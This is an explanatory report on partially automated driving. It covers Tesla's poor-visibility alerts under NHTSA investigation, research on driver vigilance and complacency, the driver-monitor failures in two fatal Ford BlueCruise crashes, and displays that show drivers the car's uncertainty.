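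Responsibility is divided this way because the car's detectors still miss some failures. The car can't warn of those, so the Level 2 driver has to catch them.

An alert still helps when the car does detect a problem. In direct comparisons, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 0.58 seconds sooner on average when they got a takeover request, a difference of 18 metres at 70 mph. In a simple average over all the studies, drivers took longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), but the studies without requests mostly tested Level 2 systems, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching the road. The direct comparisons are more reliable because they keep the other conditions the same.

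An alert can also give the driver information that isn't visible through the windscreen. A driver can see low sun or fog, but not whether the cameras are still tracking the car ahead.

### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating a detector of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a Level 2 system despite its name. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, it introduced a "degradation detection system" that should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. This covers only part of OOD detection, because the system checks for poor visibility across the scene and not for unfamiliar objects.

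In October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation (PE24031) into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), covering an estimated 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes that investigation and lists nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

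An alert that comes just before a crash is of little use. In the 70 mph example, a driver who takes 3 seconds to respond needs the alert at least 5.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. NHTSA has not published the speeds or alert times for the nine crashes, so it isn't clear how much earlier the alerts needed to come. Earlier alerts might not have prevented the crashes anyway, because glare or fog that obscures a camera's view may also obscure the driver's.

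Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, so it would probably have made no difference in the other six. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine.

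On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. For each crash, it asked for the number and type of visibility alerts and how long before the crash the last one came. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

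In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In the meta-analysis, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to requests with sound than to purely visual ones, so removing the chime could slow drivers' responses. A car at 70 mph travels 44 metres in 1.41 seconds. The estimate comes from only a few studies, mostly of Level 3 requests, so the effect in a Tesla could be different.

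NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how many real problems the system missed. The trade-off is the same as in the phantom-braking case. A change that stops the car from slowing for harmless glare could also delay or suppress the warning when glare is dangerous.

Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision and does "not make the vehicle autonomous". In April 2025 the company said that a new method of reading the camera sensors, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the problem with glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. The July letter asks Tesla whether the method would have helped in each crash, and requests everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

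The letter also quotes much bolder statements. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". But the nine crashes happened in conditions like glare, fog and airborne dust, which NHTSA calls relatively common. NHTSA also says that the drivers may not have known that FSD was struggling or that they were responsible for stepping in.

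Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. When NHTSA sent the letter, the engineering analysis was still open and the agency had not decided whether to seek a recall.

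## Why drivers pay less attention as automation improves

A Level 2 driver has to catch the hazards that the car's detectors miss. As the detectors improve, those hazards become rarer, and a driver who almost never has to intervene may watch the road less and react later. Psychologists studied this problem in other monitoring jobs decades before it reached cars.

### Fading attention, rare events, trust and lost practice

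Attention fades during long periods of monitoring, even when nothing else changes. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed clearly more double steps after the first half hour. According to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, NASA researchers later documented a related pattern in highly automated cockpits, where the more foolproof the automation became, the harder pilots found it to monitor.

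People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 in 100 did.

Signal detection theory offers an explanation, which is that people have a threshold too. Suppose a harmless scene gives the driver an impression of danger that averages 0, a hazard gives one that averages 3, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. A driver who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should react when the impression exceeds

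t = 1.5 + ln((1 − π)/π) / 3

where π is the share of scenes with a hazard. If half the scenes contain one, t is 1.5 and the driver misses 7 percent of hazards. If 1 in 100 does, t rises to 3.03 and the driver misses 51 percent. A missed hazard is much worse than a needless reaction, so a sensible driver would use a lower threshold than this. But whatever the costs, the best threshold rises as hazards become rarer.

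Drivers trust automation more with each uneventful trip. Suppose a car fails without warning 10 times per million miles, and its owner drives 13,000 automated miles a year. The owner has an 88 percent chance of going a year without a failure, or 97 percent if the manufacturer cuts the rate to 2 per million miles. Most owners of either car will see no failures in a year, so their experience gives them little reason to keep watching.

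Drivers also lose skill through lack of practice, though more slowly than they lose attention. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves the operator to deal with abnormal situations, which need the most skill, while taking away the routine work that maintains it. A driver who uses automation only on motorways still practises elsewhere, but might go months without braking hard or changing lanes in fast traffic.

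Better detection makes failures rarer and may reduce drivers' practice. It has no direct effect on how attention fades over a two-hour drive, because it doesn't make the drive longer. A reminder to look at the road could help a tired driver without correcting a mistaken belief that the car will brake.

### Evidence from other kinds of automation

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) reviews research on complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. The review found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

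Automation bias is the related tendency to rely on a system's advice instead of one's own judgement. It produces errors of omission, such as failing to brake because the car gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as following a wrong instruction. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it, which is a problem for any carmaker that relies on the owner's manual to keep drivers alert.

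Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, mostly with students operating simulated systems. Systems with the lowest degrees of automation only gather or analyse information, while more automated ones also choose an action or carry it out. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always got worse.

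| Measure | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
| Operator's workload, by self-report | −0.24 |
| Operator's awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

The trade-off was much stronger in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with correlations of +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Level 2 driving makes the same shift, because the car steers and brakes instead of just warning the driver.

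These figures measure how consistent the direction of the effect was, not how large it was. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure, and the −0.90 comes from six at most. In a later exchange about this research, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex system. The experiments also differ from OOD detection because Onnasch and colleagues compared systems that did more of the operator's job with systems that did less, whereas a better detector makes a car more reliable at the same job.

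### When fewer failures leave more hazards unhandled

Suppose a Level 2 car meets F hazards per million miles that it neither handles nor warns about, and the driver misses each with probability m. The number that nobody handles is

U = F × m

In an invented example, a car fails 10 times per million miles and its driver misses 5 percent of those failures, leaving 0.5 unhandled. Better detection then cuts the failures to 2 per million miles. If the driver stays as alert as before, unhandled failures fall to 0.1. But if the driver becomes less attentive and misses 30 percent, they rise to 0.6, which is more than before the improvement. In this example, better detection reduces unhandled failures only if the driver misses less than 25 percent of the failures that remain.

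| Failures per million miles | Miss chance at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|
| 10 (starting point) | 5% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

Halving the failures therefore helps as long as the driver's chance of missing one less than doubles. Below 0.5 failures per million miles, even a driver who misses every failure leaves fewer hazards unhandled than the attentive driver did at the start. The danger is greatest when a car fails rarely enough that drivers stop paying attention, but they still have to step in when it does.

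The chance that a driver misses a failure could change for reasons other than vigilance. If better detection first removes the failures that are easiest to detect, the remaining ones may be harder for the driver to notice too, such as an obstacle hidden by glare. Or they may be easy for a person to notice, such as a crate in plain view that the software misclassifies as road.

To replace the invented figures with real ones, researchers would need to count failures before and after a detector improved, including those that ended harmlessly, and record what the driver did each time. If drivers miss about 30 percent of failures, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 failures, or 160 million miles of driving at 2 failures per million miles. A manufacturer might have that much data. Tesla's cars cover that distance in about 19 hours at the rate the company has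 given for its fleet, though not all of it with the automation on. Finding the failures that neither the car nor the driver noticed would be harder than collecting enough miles.

### A month with partial automation

Field studies are too small to count missed hazards, so they measure signs of inattention instead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. IIHS published results for the first 10 drivers in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) and later corrected them because of errors in the video coding. In the corrected figures, published as a paper in 2021, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than 3 times as likely to show signs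 of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), a larger analysis, compared how 29 drivers behaved in the first and last two weeks of a month. In two groups of 10, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free in the second half of the month. The remaining nine drivers were highly distracted from the beginning. While using Pilot Assist, they spent more than 30 percent of the time on activities such as eating, grooming or using electronics, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

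Those nine drivers had the newest software, with better lane centring and updated attention reminders. Their results are consistent with better automation leading to more distraction, but the comparison can't establish that it does. By then the researchers were recruiting only people who drove a lot on motorways, where the system works best, so these drivers may have come to trust it sooner. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said the team couldn't be sure the differences had anything to do with the software.

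IIHS and MIT also followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot monitored their attention only with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, Autopilot showed a reminder, then sounded louder alerts, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

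The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every 3 miles. In around half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 percent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent.

The videos showed that the drivers became less attentive as the weeks passed, although the escalations alone might suggest the opposite. In the 10 seconds before and after a reminder, they more often looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They had learned how long they could ignore the reminders and how to silence them by nudging the wheel. Individual behaviour varied a lot, and one person caused 12 of the 16 lockouts.

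*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other tasks with partial automation than when driving manually, but their mental workload did not differ significantly. This counts somewhat against the idea that drivers disengage simply because supervising the car is too easy, although workload results conflict across the individual studies.

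Some drivers also misunderstand their role. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users. Of the Cadillac Super Cruise users, 53 percent said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Tesla Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. The differences may reflect marketing and the kinds of people who buy each car, as well as how the systems perform. For example, Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and its advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song.

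### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

A driver who is watching the road may still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers met an obstacle that the car would not avoid, and 21 of them (28 percent) crashed into it while looking at it.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) is a second analysis of those 76 drivers and describes the set-up. Each driver supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A hidden safety driver steered, so the automation seemed almost perfect. Before the drive, the researchers told participants that the system had limits and that they might have to intervene, for instance if there was an object in the lane.

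The obstacle was a bin bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it from 206 metres away, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid it, and swerved aside when the obstacle was about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo didn't brake or give a warning. Stopping from 70 km/h takes 32 metres when braking at 6 metres per second squared, so drivers had about 1.5 seconds to start braking. Most steered round the obstacle instead.

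Of the 46 drivers with high trust in the automation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. All 21 said afterwards that they had trusted the automation to handle the situation, and about half of them never steered. The median high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to how often they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do this crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who didn't have to. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers also have to understand that they need to act.

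Pipkorn and colleagues warn that trust may not have caused the crashes, because the drivers rated their trust afterward and crashing could have changed their answers. Earlier inattention probably played a part too, since 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. The 28 percent miss rate is close to the 30 percent invented for the worked example, but it comes from one staged event and doesn't validate that figure.

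The experiments had no group driving manually, but a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual driving with Level 2 automation. Drivers using the automation responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove themselves.

A warning can help drivers avoid a crash. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that no drivers crashed when an automated car issued a takeover request before the same kind of event. In *Automation aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, drivers who had taken over from automation steered at about the same time as manual drivers, or earlier. But the request came before the obstacle appeared, so a detector would have to recognise the problem very early to produce the same result.

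Suppose better detection leads the car to warn of a share w of its failures, instead of handling them itself. The model becomes

U = F × (w·m_w + (1 − w)·m_s)

where m_w is the chance that the driver mishandles a hazard after a warning and m_s the chance of missing one without a warning. If the car still fails 10 times per million miles but warns in time of 80 percent of the failures, and drivers mishandle 2 percent of those, the warned hazards add 0.16 to U. The silent ones can then add only 0.34 before the total passes the original 0.5. The break-even value of m_s is 17 percent, lower than the 25 percent for a car that handles those hazards itself. A driver who learns to wait for warnings could easily exceed it.

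### Drivers who stayed alert with Autopilot

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Lex Fridman and colleagues (2019) at MIT reached the more favourable conclusion that drivers had kept "functional vigilance", meaning that they still noticed important events and chose sensibly when to take over. The researchers recorded people driving Teslas in ordinary traffic, with Autopilot on for 34.8 percent of the miles. They examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot disengaged and classed 8,729 as tricky situations, then judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time.

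*MIT Study*, a summary posted by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, breaks down the drivers' responses, with a slightly different total of 8,682 tricky situations. Drivers acted before a problem developed in 90.6 percent of them and responded quickly in 4.5 percent. The other 4.9 percent fell into neither group, and no responses were slow or missed. The data cover 323,384 miles of real traffic, far more than the IIHS studies, and count against any claim that drivers inevitably stop supervising once the car steers itself.

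The sample has serious limits. Edward Niedermeyer, a critic who discloses a history of disputes with Fridman, notes in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* that many participants were Tesla owners recruited partly through online forums. They may have wanted Autopilot to look safe. The people who borrowed MIT's cars had passed a driving-record check and received more training than an ordinary buyer. Fridman and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was unusually comfortable with technology and that problems might emerge over longer periods.

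The choice of events matters even more. Fridman and colleagues started from disengagements, so their method would leave out a hazard that the driver never noticed and that caused no harm. A count of missed responses from such data will be too low.

The events were also common, with about one tricky situation every 13 miles over roughly 112,500 miles on Autopilot. A driver who has to step in that often gets regular practice and plenty of evidence that the car needs supervision. Fridman and colleagues suggest that Autopilot's imperfections may have helped keep people alert. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a loss of vigilance in a car that fails once every 500,000 miles. At that rate, the study's Autopilot miles would include only about 0.2 failures on average.

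Later work from the same MIT programme found, by contrast, that drivers looked away from the road or did unrelated tasks more often with systems like Autopilot, according to InsideEVs' *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*. Both findings can be true if drivers look away when the road seems easy and look back when it becomes difficult. That strategy works for a busy junction the driver can see coming, but nothing prompts the driver to look back for a crate in an otherwise empty lane.

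The newest naturalistic data has a similar gap because it doesn't establish whether drivers anticipated danger before taking over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and analysed 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, but this may be because pressing the brake often switches the system off.

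The danger also didn't end as soon as the driver took over. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The dataset contains only takeovers, so it leaves out drivers who never reacted and can't be used to estimate the miss chance in the model.

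### The missing experiment

No published study appears to isolate the effect of better OOD detection on drivers' vigilance. Among the field studies, the three Volvo groups come closest, but the reminders and the type of driver changed along with the steering software. Laboratory studies can control such differences but can't easily make failures rare. In George, Suryana and colleagues' *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), researchers warned 24 people that the automation might fail, then had them drive a simulator in which it failed silently in every automated trial. That design suits a study of how people share control with a car, but participants who meet a failure every two minutes have little chance to become complacent.

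A manufacturer could run the experiment while releasing an update. Companies often update some cars before others, and choosing the first cars at random would create two comparable groups of drivers. The two software versions would need the same steering, alerts and driver monitoring, and differ only in how often the detector misses hazards. A camera in each car could then measure how much more, if at all, drivers with the better detector look away over the following months. Because the drivers who crashed on the test track were looking at the obstacle, the researchers would also need to count missed hazards, which would take far longer to accumulate than glances.

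## Monitoring drivers and telling them what the car is unsure of

Carmakers fit driver monitoring systems because drivers stop watching the road. These systems estimate whether the driver is paying attention and issue an alert if not. Researchers have also tested displays that show how uncertain the car is, hoping drivers will look up when needed. Two fatal crashes in 2024 showed that a driver can easily satisfy a monitor without watching the road.

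### What steering sensors and cameras measure

A torque sensor measures the driver's turning force on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. The month-long Autopilot study showed that it can miss a hand resting on the wheel, and it cannot detect where the driver is looking. On the trip that ended in a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's steering force for a total of 25 seconds. The figure appears in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two later crashes involving Fords.

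Both Fords were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's head and eyes. Its software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the instruments, and counts only the windscreen as attention to the road. Its estimate of gaze direction can be off by up to 4.1 degrees. That is an error of about 7 metres, or nearly two lanes, at a distance of 100 metres, so the camera can't show whether the driver is looking at a crate or at the empty lane beside it.

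Neither device measures whether the driver understands the scene. Some of the drivers who crashed on the test track had their eyes on the obstacle and their hands on the wheel, so both kinds of monitor might have rated them attentive.

### Five seconds in San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and its driver was using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

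The road was dry, straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for the last 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. The Ford's driver told police that he was following directions to a charging station, which the centre screen would have displayed. The camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start (metres) |
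|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 167 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 107 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 40 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 |

He looked ahead for a total of 1 second, and no glance lasted more than 0.4 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes 93 metres of firm braking. Only the glance at 120 metres came early enough for him to stop, and he would have had to brake within 0.8 seconds. If he had recognised the Honda at the start of that glance and braked 1.5 seconds later, he would have hit it at about 37 mph.

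People can recognise a hazard that quickly if they expect one. The NTSB cites an experiment in which viewers spotted hazards in road clips lasting up to 0.45 seconds when half the clips contained one. In another experiment, only 1 clip in 100 contained a hazard, and viewers missed 57 percent of them. On a nearly empty motorway at night, a driver has little reason to expect a stopped car.

Drivers also respond more slowly to hazards after looking away. In a simulator study that the NTSB describes, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. Collisions were more frequent after the long glances, and there were none after the short ones.

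The monitor rated the San Antonio driver attentive throughout the five seconds, with medium to high confidence, and issued no alert.

### How short glances reset the timer

BlueCruise classes a driver as distracted after they look away continuously for 5 seconds. It then issues an alert, followed by louder and more insistent ones, and finally slows the car if the driver doesn't look back. But a forward glance of 0.2 seconds normally resets the timer. In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver's longest look at the screen was 1.6 seconds, well below the limit.

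The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. According to the NTSB, the car must alert the driver after 3 seconds of looking away continuously, or when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within 30. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count of shorter glances. The table applies both sets of rules to drivers who repeat the same pattern.

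| Repeated pattern | Share of time looking away | First alert, Ford's timer | First alert, Euro NCAP's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 seconds away, 0.2 ahead | 96% | Never | 3 seconds |
| The San Antonio driver's last five seconds | 80% | Never | About 12 seconds |
| 2.9 seconds away, 2 ahead | 59% | Never | Never |

Counting accumulated glances closes most of the gap, but a driver could still look away for more than half the time without an alert.

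It might not have prevented the San Antonio crash either. The driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. If the count of short glances had restarted at the second alert, it could not have reached 10 seconds in the 8 that remained. If the count had carried over the glance that triggered the alert, it could have reached 10 as early as 6 seconds before impact, or not at all, depending on where he looked during the 3 seconds that the camera data doesn't cover.

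The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That may be too high, because most of the glance that triggered the alert with 29 seconds left must have come before the 30 seconds began. The records establish that he looked away for about 10 seconds, which is still a third of the time.

Drivers have to look away from the road ahead to check mirrors and side roads, so a stricter monitor that requires a 2-second look ahead will issue more alerts to people who are driving properly.

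### A phone in front of the windscreen

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. According to the police, the Prius had broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and again neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

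The monitor recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for all of the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The camera sits below that point and faces the driver, so it can't record what is between the wheel and the windscreen.

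Investigators reproduced her position with a stand-in driver in another Mach-E. Whenever he looked at a phone held in that position, upright or sideways, the monitor recorded him as looking at the windscreen. Euro NCAP's rules require a car to detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

The driver had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A blood test also found cannabis, but that result is hard to interpret because the collection time is missing. Ford designed the monitor to detect distraction, not drunkenness or drowsiness, so a drunk driver who appeared to be watching the road would have passed its check even without the phone trick.

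The road allowed a clear view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away, or about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked firmly would have stopped in about 136 metres at that speed, or 64 metres at the speed limit. But a Hyundai Genesis in front of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars moments earlier and may have hidden them for part of those 5 seconds. The NTSB couldn't tell for how long, because the Ford's record of the traffic ahead covers only the last 2 seconds.

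### Why the cars didn't brake

A stopped car is a familiar object, so a better OOD detector alone would probably not have prevented either crash. Ford's adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but at speeds above 65 mph it would not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it designed the system this way to avoid false alarms from signs, bridges and other fixed objects.

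Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that can operate at any speed above 3 mph, but it brakes only when it has high confidence that the hazard is real. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera system first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. Its confidence was 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle at night at motorway speed.

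The driver was therefore the only protection against a stopped car. The owner's manual warns in general terms that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph limit. The car wouldn't need to estimate uncertainty to tell drivers about a fixed limit like this, because it always measures its speed. It could display a message whenever it is going too fast to brake for stopped traffic.

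Such a message might not have helped these two drivers. The NTSB did not consider unfamiliarity with the system a factor in either crash, and less than 30 seconds before impact both drivers had received an alert to look at the road.

### The NTSB's findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation display, which stemmed from over-reliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position, as contributing factors. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why he had stopped in the lane.

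The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction due to over-reliance on the automation and misuse of it. The driver was probably distracted by the phone. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its speed-limit system. Drivers can use BlueCruise without that system, or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

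The finding of over-reliance is an inference from the drivers' behaviour. The NTSB interviewed neither of them, and people also crash while looking at screens and phones when driving manually. The two crashes show that the monitor failed to detect inattention, but they don't show how much of it the automation caused.

The NTSB recommended that the driver monitors in new Ford vehicles add up short glances away from the road, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and issue alerts early enough to minimize the time drivers look away. It asked NHTSA to require the same of all new Level 2 cars. It also wants BlueCruise to work only when emergency braking is on. Drivers can currently switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither of these drivers had done so. The NTSB also wants Level 2 cars to record alerts and system faults.

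The NTSB can't order any of this. In letters dated 14 April, it asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to reply within 90 days (NTSB, 2026). The European Union already requires distraction warnings in new cars, while the United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring.

Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". In a statement quoted in CarPro's *NTSB cites driver inattention in BlueCruise fatal crashes*, it emphasised that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". This only partly answers the criticism. In San Antonio, the Honda's driver had been drinking, but the NTSB ruled out intoxication of the Ford's driver. The criticism also concerned the system's design, which can be inadequate even when every part works as intended.

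### Showing drivers the car's uncertainty

A gaze monitor responds only to the driver, while an uncertainty display responds only to how difficult the road is. If the display works, drivers will trust the car where it is reliable and watch more closely where it isn't.

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a symbol that showed drivers when the automation was uncertain. Participants in a simulator did other tasks while the car drove itself, with a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. Only one of the two groups saw the symbol. When the automation failed, that group had a longer time to collision, and so a larger safety margin. They also understood better that the system could fail, yet they gave it higher trust ratings.

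In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013), 59 Swedish drivers supervised a simulated car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. These drivers took control faster than the other group when they had to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

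Both teams interpreted their results as an improvement, although trust rose in one experiment and fell in the other. A higher or lower average trust rating can't establish that trust is accurate, because accurate trust has to change with the situation. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing accuracy. Drivers in a simulator did a visual search task while a stylised heartbeat and a number showed the car's uncertainty. They adjusted how much they watched the road according to the uncertainty shown and took over more safely, but the display increased their workload and made them worse at the search task.

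These experiments suggest that drivers can use such information when it is correct. In a simulator, the researchers decide when the display signals uncertainty, but on the road that depends on the detector, which may be wrong with high confidence. The San Antonio car never requested emergency braking, and the Philadelphia car registered no vehicle between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before impact. A display based on those outputs might have indicated a clear road. Tesla's poor-visibility alerts had the same weakness.

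Heavy snow also gives a driver time to prepare, because it usually lasts for a while and is visible through the windscreen. A crate that the car first flags at 150 metres gives the driver 4.5 seconds at 120 km/h, and glancing at a display takes up some of that time.

### When most warnings are false

An uncertainty display can do harm if drivers stop reacting when it lights up but still take an unlit display as a sign that the road is safe. In the earlier example, a car fails silently twice per million miles and its driver misses 30 percent of those failures. Suppose the car's maker adds a display that lights up for 1 percent of miles, and that 80 percent of the failures happen in those miles. The figures for the driver's behaviour are invented.

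| Driver's behaviour | Failures missed, display lit | Failures missed, display dark | Unhandled failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | – | 30% | 0.60 |
| Watches when it is lit, relaxes when it is dark | 5% | 50% | 0.28 |
| Ignores it when it is lit, relaxes when it is dark | 30% | 50% | 0.68 |

The display more than halves unhandled failures if the driver responds to it, but makes them more common if the driver doesn't. Drivers will tend to ignore it as they gain experience with it, because it will seem to light up for no reason. Someone who drives 13,000 automated miles a year will see it lit for 130 of them, and will meet a failure in those miles about once every 48 years. Even so, miles with the display lit are about 400 times as risky as miles with it off.

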